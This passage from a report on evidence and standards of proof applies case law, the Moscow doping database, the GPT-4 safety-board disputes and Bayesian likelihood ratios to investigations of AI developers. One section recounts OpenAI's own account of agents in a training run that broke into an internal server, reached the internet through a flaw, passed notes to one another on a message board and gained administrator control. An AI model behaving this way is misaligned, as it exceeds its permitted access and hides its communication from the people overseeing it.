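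The method is also hard to use on senior people. By the time an executive testifies, her lawyers have usually read the documents the company handed over and prepared her to answer questions about them. It should work better with records from outside the company. If a cloud provider's bill shows a job on 20,000 chips in April, the investigator could ask the head of research to describe the spring's largest training runs, then ask about April, and only then produce the bill. If she leaves the job out, she may be hiding it, or it may have crashed after two days and she forgot about it. The scheduler entries should show whether it crashed.

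### Two copies of a Moscow database

A second copy of a record can settle a dispute that would otherwise depend on one person's word. Grigory Rodchenkov ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory until 2015, then moved to the United States and said he had helped cover up doping by Russian athletes. Russian officials attacked his credibility. The laboratory's database of test results could show whether positive tests had disappeared, but Russia controlled the laboratory.

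In 2017 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) obtained a copy of the database from a whistleblower. In January 2019 its staff collected another from the laboratory. The two copies should have matched for tests between 2012 and 2015, but hundreds of suspicious results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the laboratory's.

That comparison showed only that at least one copy was wrong. Somebody hostile to Russia could in principle have added false results to the whistleblower's version. WADA's investigators therefore examined the data from the laboratory's computers and found evidence of deletions and backdated files. Some of the changes dated from December 2018 and January 2019, after WADA had demanded the data. The investigators also concluded that somebody had planted messages to make it look as though Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes.

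Russian authorities blamed Rodchenkov and his former colleagues for manipulating the database and said some differences came from the way the system worked. In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport held that Russia's anti-doping agency had failed to ensure delivery of authentic data. It imposed two years of sanctions, half of what WADA had wanted.

The copies were good evidence of what the database had contained and whether somebody had changed it. They couldn't confirm some of what Rodchenkov said, such as who had ordered the cover-up. His testimony and the database still had to be judged separately on each point.

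In an AI investigation, a second copy of the company's records could be a software vendor's backup of an experiment tracker, or transcripts that an outside evaluator received before the dispute began. Such a copy is most useful if it left the company's control before anyone there had a reason to change it. If it differs from the company's version, the investigator should ask for the edit history and deletion logs, because the difference alone doesn't establish which version is right.

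### GPT-4 and the safety board

Claims that OpenAI skipped a safety review for GPT-4 often conflate two episodes that happened about a year apart and involved different versions of the model. Each episode needs its own timeline.

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it, according to a 2024 letter to Sam Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan. Microsoft first denied this but later acknowledged that small tests in Bing had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It said the board approved the tests afterwards.

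The words "early version" might explain the denial. If a spokesman asked colleagues whether Bing had used GPT-4 in 2022, someone thinking of the finished model could honestly have said no. Poor record-keeping or a deliberate falsehood could also explain it, and Microsoft does not appear to have said which it was. But the central fact no longer seems to be in dispute, because Microsoft has admitted it despite having the most reason to deny it.

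What OpenAI's directors knew is a separate question. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she was concerned Altman wasn't forthcoming enough. Helen Toner, another former director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The Daily Journal quotes her as saying she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things".

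According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said an independent review found that the board had not dismissed Altman over how safe or secure the products were, how fast the company was developing them or the state of its finances. Nor had the board acted over anything OpenAI had told its investors, customers or partners. This finding is compatible with the former directors' accounts because the list doesn't mention statements to the board itself. A director could also have thought the Indian test harmless but still objected to not being told about it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the investigators dealt with the Indian test.

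The later episode probably concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she replied "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. The court did not name the model in the passages that news organisations quoted, but The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

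Murati also said that she checked with Jason Kwon, who was in charge of OpenAI's legal department, and confirmed that his account and Altman's were not the same, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026). Her testimony bears on four propositions, with very different strength:

- Altman told her that the lawyers had cleared the model. She heard this herself, so her testimony is direct evidence.
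- The lawyers hadn't cleared it. Here she relies on what Kwon told her, so Kwon's own testimony or messages would be better evidence.
- Altman knew that they hadn't. Her "no" shows what she believed, but she could only infer what he knew.
- OpenAI released the model without the board's review. The published extracts of her testimony don't settle this.

An innocent explanation is possible. Kwon may have said that an update to an approved model didn't need a full review, and Altman may have taken that to mean it needed none. Altman could also have spoken to a different lawyer. Even a one-line message from Kwon to Altman, sent before the release, might settle this. The safety board's minutes should show whether it reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, if they identify the exact version.

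According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman that contained screenshots. Murati reportedly supplied the screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board. If so, the memo isn't a second source independent of her testimony, although the original messages in the screenshots could still support her. Sutskever didn't send the memo to Altman, so Altman had no chance to point out missing context before the directors read it.

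Murati's own conduct also complicates her testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him. She said she feared the company would fall apart. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, writes that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". She now runs another AI company, which gives her a possible motive to criticise Altman. None of this contradicts her account of the conversation about the lawyers, since she could have believed that Altman lied to her and still thought that sacking him would be worse.

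Even the reports of what she said in court differ. Khaleej Times says she used the phrase "creating chaos" to describe Altman, but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says she was describing Musk. The Khaleej Times version fits better with the rest of her reported testimony, in which she complained that Altman told different people opposite things. An investigator should still get the official transcript or the video before relying on either report.

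Altman defended himself in general terms when he testified. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He does not appear to have given a detailed public account of his conversation with Murati about the lawyers.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI and Altman in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati or which versions of GPT-4 the safety board had reviewed.

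### Who knew before the Hugging Face breach?

The dispute over what OpenAI knew before July 2026 has a similar problem. People use "OpenAI knew" to mean that an engineer saw something strange, that a security manager understood it, or that a top executive accepted the risk. The company's technical report gives enough dates to tell some of these meanings apart.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI | Who noticed at the time |
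|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in a training run tries to break into an internal software server to reach the internet | OpenAI doesn't say |
| May 12–13 | Agents begin leaving notes for one another on the server | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Around May 26 | Agents use a flaw in the server to reach the internet | An internal team sees use of the message board and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the research network | Responders link this to a hacking test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
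| July 5 | Another alert follows a server outage | Responders find that somebody has gained administrator control of the server |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI doesn't say who approved this |

OpenAI also states that, when it was fixing the server on July 5 and 6, it was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

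The internal team's observation in May is consistent with the leaders' ignorance in July if nobody passed the information on. The June alert is harder to reconcile with that ignorance, because by then the company's own security responders had connected the board to a hacking test. Their managers may not have read the incident record, or may have missed its importance. An investigator should ask for that record, the list of people who received it and any edits made since. The on-call staff must also have given their advice to somebody, who could say what else the staff told them.

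News reports can make OpenAI's knowledge sound more definite than the company's own account does. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were using a software vulnerability to reach the internet. OpenAI says that an internal team observed the forbidden access around that time, but doesn't say whether the team had worked out how the agents got it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is closer to OpenAI's wording.

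In a separate set of warnings, two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The Times saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed.

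OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He doesn't appear to have disputed that the emails exist.

These emails may concern a different fact from the technical report, even though the two seem to conflict. An executive can be warned that monitoring is inadequate without learning that agents are already using a message board. The employees might even have sent the emails before the first incident on May 8. The public accounts don't give the emails' exact dates or name the executives who replied. Those executives may not be the "leaders responsible for incident detection and response" that OpenAI refers to.

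DT Next reports that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Altman wasn't closely involved. This suggests interviewing Brockman and Stuckey, but it doesn't prove that either received the emails. Before showing either man the emails or the June incident record, an investigator should ask him what he knew about the agents' behaviour before July and when he learned it.

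OpenAI's silence about the emails may not have been deliberate. In August, Rep. Greg Casar's office asked whether models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. Constantin reports that, according to the lawmakers' October letter, OpenAI's reply of August 31 didn't mention the staff warnings. The reply pointed to a conference talk, a blog post and published assessments, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office. Whoever drafted it may not have known about the emails or may have read the question narrowly, or somebody may have chosen to leave the emails out. Earlier drafts and messages between the people who prepared the reply could help show which.

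JFrog, which makes the server software, could be a third source. OpenAI reported a vulnerability to JFrog on July 6, the day before hacking tests resumed. JFrog's copy of that report, and any emails sent with it, could show what OpenAI's security staff understood at the time. If the staff described groups of agents passing messages through the server, it would be harder to argue that the communication had gone unnoticed. A report of only a software flaw would fit OpenAI's account, but a routine vulnerability report might leave out the agents' messages even if the staff knew about them.

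According to Constantin, OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The replay is evidence of what better monitoring might have caught, and it may support the two employees' complaint, but it doesn't show that anybody saw such a warning in July.

Public evidence indicates that an internal OpenAI team knew about forbidden internet access around May 26, and that responders knew about the message board by June 27. It does not establish whether any top executive knew about either before the breach. The dated emails, the June incident record and the recipients' testimony would probably settle that.

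## When does indirect evidence support a charge?

Indirect evidence can be enough to open an inquiry, bring a charge or even convict, but each requires more of it than the one before. Indirect evidence, also called circumstantial evidence, supports a fact by inference. An electricity bill might suggest that a cluster was training a model, whereas an engineer who testifies that she started the training run gives direct evidence of it. Most of what an outsider can learn about a secret training run is indirect.

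### From suspicion to proof

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before acting. American law uses several.

| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe | Some factual basis for thinking that somebody has broken the law | The FTC's decision to issue its own complaint |
| Probable cause | A fair probability, given all the circumstances | Search warrants, arrests and criminal charges |
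| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil trials, probably including one under SB 53 |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No doubt of the kind that would make a person hesitate in a serious matter | Criminal convictions |

US agencies need very little evidence to open an inquiry. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information just to check that a company is obeying the law. The demand has to be relevant, reasonably specific and within the agency's powers. An unexplained gap in a cluster's chip-hours would easily justify such a demand.

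Investigators can also respond to ambiguous evidence in stages. Baker and colleagues, writing about treaties between states, suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious site more closely, and then seek more intrusive access. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the other side switch off some clusters in the meantime. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for unresolved suspicions, to deter anyone from committing a large violation through several ambiguous ones. An American court couldn't impose partial penalties in this way. If a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer broke the law, the developer pays nothing rather than 40% of the penalty.

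A civil charge needs little more evidence than an inquiry. The FTC's "reason to believe" standard has no precise definition, and courts won't normally review the agency's decision to bring a charge until its case is over. The lawyers who sign a state's civil complaint must have evidence for its claims or expect to find it through discovery, so California could sue OpenAI "based on information and belief". A federal court would also dismiss a complaint if the facts alleged in it didn't make the claim plausible.

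Criminal charges matter here mainly if somebody lied to investigators or destroyed evidence. The legal minimum for a charge is probable cause, which can rest on hearsay, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Preliminary Examination and Grand Jury*. But prosecutors usually want more. The U.S. Department of Justice tells its lawyers to prosecute if they believe the admissible evidence "will probably be sufficient to obtain and sustain a conviction". The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, in *Crime Charging* (2020), requires admissible evidence of every element of the crime. A grand jury might therefore indict based on an engineer's memory of what her manager told her, but a careful prosecutor would wait until the manager had testified.

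### The anonymous letter in *Illinois v. Gates*

In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a local couple, Sue and Lance Gates. It claimed that Sue would drive to Florida, leave the car to be loaded with drugs and fly home, and that Lance would fly down and drive the car back. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight to Florida. Federal agents watched him arrive, spend the night in a room registered to Susan Gates and drive north with a woman the next morning. A judge issued a search warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

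The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 1983 that the letter alone would not have justified the warrant, because it did not show that the writer was honest or how the writer knew. But the police had confirmed much of the story. The Court dropped an older test that required a tip to pass separate checks of the source's honesty and knowledge. It asked instead whether all the circumstances together gave a "fair probability" that police would find evidence of a crime.

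The travel that police confirmed was legal, and one detail in the tip was wrong, since Sue drove home with her husband instead of flying. An investigator with an anonymous tip about a training run could build a similar case from innocent details. Suppose the tip gives a model's code name, the building where it was trained and the six weeks when the training took place. If a software vendor's invoices contain the code name and the building's power use rose in those weeks, the rest of the tip becomes more believable.

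Courts have refused to turn "fair probability" into a percentage. In *Gates*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that situations vary too much for fixed rules and that people without legal training often have to apply the standard in a hurry. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Court said probable cause is incapable of "quantification into percentages". The legal scholar Laurence Tribe also objected to percentages in 1971, because a court that told jurors to convict at 95% certainty would be openly accepting that up to one in 20 of the people they convicted at that level could be innocent.

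This refusal is harder to defend when the evidence comes from a test with a measurable error rate. Goldberg, in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, gives drug-sniffing dogs, facial recognition and DNA matching as examples. An alarm from a data centre's power meter would be another.

### Unexplained money and unexplained chip-hours

US federal law does not rank indirect evidence below direct evidence. In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court called circumstantial evidence "intrinsically no different from testimonial evidence", because either kind can mislead a jury. In *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003), the Court held that a worker didn't need direct evidence to have a jury consider whether discrimination was one of her employer's motives. In *United States v. Nelson* (1969), the Ninth Circuit accepted that one inference can rest on another. An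 investigator looking into a training run may need to reason this way, inferring computing from electricity use and then training from the computing.

California's criminal courts tell jurors that if the circumstantial evidence supports two reasonable conclusions, one of guilt and one of innocence, they must accept the one of innocence. *Holland* held that federal judges need not give a similar instruction if they explain reasonable doubt properly. A lawsuit under SB 53 would be civil, so California's stricter rule wouldn't apply.

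*Holland* is also the closest legal parallel to an unexplained chip-hour gap. Marion Holland and his wife ran a hotel. Tax agents added up what the couple owned at the start and end of 1948, allowed for their spending, and found that their wealth had grown by about $32,000. The couple had reported taxable income of $10,211. The government argued that the difference was hidden income. The couple replied that they'd had more than $100,000 in cash all along.

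The government had no direct evidence to disprove the couple's claim about the bag of cash. Instead, it showed that they had gone through years of hardship in the 1920s and 1930s, lost their furniture over an unpaid $92.20 and later bought assets in instalments, which people with $100,000 in cash seldom do. The Court upheld the convictions but warned that the method was dangerous for innocent people. An honest taxpayer may be unable to explain money from long ago, and jurors may treat the government's charts as proof of a crime because "bare figures have a way of acquiring an existence of their own." The Court's safeguards also apply quite well to investigations of AI developers.

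| Safeguard in *Holland* | Equivalent for a chip-hour gap |
|---|---|
| A reasonably certain figure for the couple's wealth at the start | A complete list of clusters and working chips |
| Checks on their explanations, where agents could reasonably make them | Checks on crash reports, maintenance tickets and claims of idle time |
| A likely source of hidden taxable income | Signs that the missing hours went on training, such as new checkpoints |
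| An increase that belongs to the tax year in question | Hours that belong to a particular model and period |
| Evidence of wilfulness beyond the missing income | Evidence of what managers knew, beyond the missing hours |

The hardest part may be showing when a violation happened. The jury convicted Holland of tax evasion for 1948 but acquitted him for 1946 and 1947, although the couple's wealth had grown over the whole period. Under SB 53, chip-hours from 2025 can count towards a model's total compute, but the law's disclosure duties did not apply until January 2026.

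Indirect evidence can be enough to convict, but it can also fall short. On June 1, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld a man's conspiracy conviction over the burning of his vehicle. The evidence included his money troubles, his repeated requests to "get rid of" the vehicle, a false theft report and an insurance claim. Each of these made the others harder to explain innocently. By contrast, the appeals court in *United States v. Andres Garcia* threw out a drug conviction that relied on a federal agent's interpretation of guarded phone calls. The court assumed that this evidence might have justified a search warrant or a wiretap, but found that it wasn't enough to convict.

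Juries may also give indirect evidence less weight than the law allows. *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* reports research in which jurors routinely undervalued evidence such as fingerprints and DNA and overvalued eyewitness testimony and confessions, even though the record of false convictions suggests that the physical evidence is normally more reliable. A state with only power data and chip counts might therefore also want an engineer to testify, even if her testimony added little.

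### Combining the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports an accusation. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless, and a ratio below 1 means that it favours the company. The rule for combining evidence is:

Odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

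Suppose an operator declares that a site only serves finished models, and the accusation is that it carried out a large undeclared training run there last week. The investigator starts by assuming that one such site in 100 would have done so, which gives odds of 1 to 99. A power alarm then goes off. At the 96% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues found in simulations, its ratio is 96 ÷ 1, or 96. The other ratios here are invented for illustration:

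| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Power alarm | 96 | 96 to 99 | 49% |
| Unexplained chip-hour gap | 4 | 384 to 99 | 80% |
| Independent witness | 3 | 1,152 to 99 | 92% |
| Credible document with an innocent explanation | 0.1 | 115 to 99 | 54% |

The gap would have a ratio of 4 if 80% of sites with a secret run had such a gap and 20% of other sites did. The document could be a customer's dated order for a huge batch of automated translations. Its ratio would be 0.1 if an innocent company were ten times as likely as a guilty one to have such a document.

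The power alarm is very accurate, yet on its own it leaves the accusation slightly more likely to be false than true. Among 10,000 such sites, 100 would have a secret run and 96 of those would set off the alarm, but so would 99 of the 9,900 innocent sites. The result depends heavily on how common secret runs are. If only one site in 1,000 had one, the same four pieces of evidence would make the accusation about 10% likely to be true, instead of 54%. If one in ten did, the figure would be about 93%. Nobody knows the true rate, since no authority appears to have proved a case against a leading developer.

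### When the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. Suppose the witness is an analyst who saw the same chip-hour report as the investigator and drew the same conclusion. Her statement then has a ratio of 1, because she would say the same thing whether or not there had been a secret run. The probability stays at 80% after her interview and drops to 28% after the document.

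The alarm and the chip-hour gap may also have the same cause. A large batch of translations can produce a regular power cycle that sets off the alarm, and if staff forgot to log the job, it would also leave a gap. An investigator who treated the two as separate evidence would be counting one innocent job twice.

Jobs like this also make the alarm weaker evidence. Suppose one in ten sites without a training run is doing lawful work that always sets off the alarm. The false-alarm rate then rises from 1% to about 11%, and the alarm's ratio drops from 96 to about 9. With the other three ratios unchanged, the final probability falls from 54% to 10%.

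More alarms from the same site wouldn't help much. If the lawful job lasts all day, it sets off three alarms in a row, and the ratio is still about 9. Multiplying 96 × 96 × 96 to get almost 900,000 would be valid only if the alarms were independent. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues kept a run's rhythm and background jobs fixed for the whole day, so they don't treat its five-minute recordings as independent. They also warn that false alarms at a real site could be more closely linked than in their model, and recommend setting the threshold from the site's own data.

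In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California prosecutor treated overlapping evidence as independent. Witnesses to a robbery had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and a moustache in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor assigned a probability to each feature, multiplied the probabilities and told the jury that a random couple had a one in 12 million chance of matching. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for the individual figures, and the features were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches.

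### Objections to the numbers

The calculation is less exact than it looks. An investigator has no data on how often innocent clusters have unexplained gaps, so a ratio of 2 for the gap would be as easy to defend as 4, and it would lower the final result from 54% to 37%. A company could fairly complain that the state had chosen the ratio that raised the result above 50%.

Relying on numbers alone can also lead to results that most people find unjust. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. A spectator chosen at random probably didn't pay, yet it seems wrong to hold that person liable without any evidence specific to him. Similarly, if a survey showed that 60% of developers in a country had hidden a training run, a regulator with no other evidence shouldn't be able to fine every developer there. Psychologists have found that people are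 reluctant to find someone liable on a bare statistic even when they accept that liability is probable. *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* argues that a simple probability threshold can't explain this reluctance.

Cohen also pointed out that a plaintiff could win a civil case that is probably wrong overall, because courts usually ask whether the plaintiff has proved each element. If a state proves each of four independent elements to 70%, it could win even though the chance that all four are true is 0.7^4, or about 24%.

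The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts in practice compare whole explanations of the evidence, and that they should. On their account, the better explanation wins a civil case, while a criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence. Similarly, in the EU competition case *Aalborg Portland* (2004), the Court of Justice accepted that coincidences and other indications, taken together, can prove an infringement if there is no other plausible explanation. Nobody appears to have tested that rule under the AI Act.

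For the power alarm, this approach would compare two explanations, a secret training run and an unlogged translation job. Training should have left checkpoints and a record of falling loss, while translation should have left billions of words of output and a paying customer. If the company can produce the output, its translation explanation is much stronger. If it can produce neither the output nor the customer, that explanation looks weak, even though nobody has assigned it a probability.

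The better of two explanations may still be wrong, for example if the real cause was a faulty meter and neither side thought of it. There is also no clear test of how much better an explanation has to be. It probably makes sense for investigators to use the numbers privately, to find which assumption matters most and what to check next, and to present the case to a court as a comparison of explanations.

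### Proving a run is not proving a violation

The 54% in the worked example is the probability that the run took place, which is only the first of the four facts that a charge may need. It is not the probability that the company broke the law.

| Evidence | The run took place | A duty covered it | The developer did not disclose it | Responsible people knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power alarm or chip-hour gap | Moderate | Weak: rough size at best | None | None |
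| Checkpoints with scheduler entries | Strong | Moderate: compute and dates | None | Weak: who submitted the jobs |
| Customer contracts and access grants | Weak | Strong: whether outsiders had the model | None | Weak |
| The regulator's own files | None | None | Strong | None |
| A risk assessment with an executive's reply | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Strong |

The chance that all the facts needed for a charge are true can't be higher than the chance of the least certain one. Suppose the state is 99% sure that a company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but only 20% sure that anyone outside the company had access to it. The probability that the company owed the public a transparency report is then at most 20%, however strong the proof of training. The investigator should look for evidence of outside access, such as a customer, instead of collecting more electricity bills to prove the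 training.

Knowledge is the hardest thing to infer from machine records, but indirect evidence can prove it. In *Barnes v. United States* (1973), a man had stolen Treasury cheques made out to people he didn't know, and nothing suggested a plausible innocent reason. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a jury could infer he knew they were stolen. In *Holland*, the jury could infer wilfulness from a consistent pattern of underreporting and from income missing from the couple's books. A jury could draw a similar inference about a manager who approved chips for the same unnamed project every week for three months and left it out of every board report.

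The inference has to point to a particular person. In *Pringle*, police found cocaine behind the armrest of a car with three men in it, and none of them would say whose it was. The Supreme Court held that police had probable cause to arrest any of the three, because the car was small and the men were probably acting together. It distinguished an earlier case in which officers had searched every customer in a tavern because they suspected the bartender. Three executives who ran a project together look more like the men in the car, while two thousand employees who could have opened its page on the company intranet look more like the tavern's customers.

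### What missing records can prove

A missing record is evidence against a company if an innocent company would probably still have it. The same likelihood ratio applies, again with invented figures:

| What is missing | Chance if the company hid a run | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed chip telemetry that the software always deletes after 15 days | 100% | 100% | 1 |
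| Intermediate checkpoints, which staff often delete to save space | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| One project's entries in an otherwise complete scheduler database | 30% | 1% | 30 |

The gap in the scheduler database is strong evidence because routine deletion would have removed other projects' entries too. It is stronger still if the company controlled the record, knew that investigators would want it and can't explain the loss. Courts can also penalize a party for losing evidence it had a duty to keep, but an investigator can reasonably draw an inference from the loss even where no penalty applies.

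The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Holland*. A jury may infer wilfulness from a complete lack of books together with proof of unreported income, but growing wealth alone might not justify that inference if the taxpayer's books look correct. The Hollands had destroyed the cash register tapes on which their books were based, and this counted against them. In an earlier case against a gambling boss whose businesses had destroyed their few records, the Court refused to treat "skilful concealment" as "an invincible barrier to proof".

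But the government had independent evidence of hidden income in both cases. A missing log can strengthen other evidence that a run took place. Letting it replace that evidence would be unfair, because a developer with sloppy records could then face a charge over a model that never existed.

Refusing to cooperate is slightly different because the company chooses to do it. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. SB 53 contains no such presumption, and a company may be right to object to a very broad request.

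### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used physical traces to detect a false declaration by North Korea, which had said that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the samples to laboratories. One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, and separation removes the americium that has built up. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations over about three years, and the plutonium didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel.

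Baker and colleagues explain that the IAEA checks whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. The samples were strong evidence that North Korea's declaration was incorrect and incomplete, but they couldn't show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

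The IAEA's board limited its finding to what the evidence supported. In April 1993 it concluded that North Korea was not complying with its inspection agreement, and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It did not claim to have proved that North Korea had built a bomb or diverted a particular amount of material.

An AI investigator might find a similar mismatch. Suppose a developer declares that it finished training a model in March, but the model can describe events from June with no internet access and nothing about them in its instructions. Somebody has probably changed the weights since March, so the declaration was wrong or is out of date. But a small fine-tuning job could have taught the model about June, so the mismatch is poor evidence of a large secret run. If the law covers the declaration, the state could charge the developer with making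 a false statement without proving how much training took place.

The comparison with North Korea makes AI investigators' evidence look stronger than it is in one respect. A company can change the date on a file, so file dates are less reliable than the decay rate of plutonium, which North Korea couldn't change.

### Access and similarity

Companies that use stolen trade secrets seldom admit it, so US courts let a plaintiff prove use indirectly. Plaintiffs usually show that the defendant had access to the secret and then released something suspiciously similar. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes several such cases. In one, Autodesk alleged that a rival's software had the same quirks and bugs as its own, which independent programmers would be very unlikely to produce. The judge let the case continue.

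The firm's most useful example is *WeRide v. Huang* (2019). WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused former staff of taking its source code to a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar on the front centre of the roof, like WeRide and unlike most competitors. The court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. In 2020 it ruled against AllRide because evidence had been destroyed, so the ten-week inference was never tested at trial.

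Beck Reed Riden thinks this reasoning will be harder to apply to AI models, because developers release new abilities all the time and even their own researchers can't fully explain where a particular ability came from. The firm also discusses a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets that former xAI employees had taken. Judge Lin dismissed the claims because xAI hadn't alleged facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to the taking. The fact that a few new employees had access to the secrets didn't show that OpenAI had received or used them. An investigator who found a rival's dataset on one engineer's laptop would have the same difficulty proving that the company trained on it.

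Planted errors could make the similarity much stronger evidence. The owner of a private dataset could include a few invented facts and never publish them. If a competitor's model repeated several of them, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. It would suggest the model had learned from the dataset or somebody else's copy of it. It wouldn't show how large the training run was or whether the developer had to disclose it.

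The argument from speed may be more useful for catching an undisclosed run, because an investigator can test it with a calculation. Suppose a developer says that it trained a new model from scratch in the ten days before release, on its only cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could supply about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. If the model's size and training data imply that training required 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the run should have taken about 29 days. The developer may have started earlier than it said, used other chips or started from an older model. An older checkpoint would settle whether it started from an older model, and a cloud provider's bill should show whether it rented more chips.
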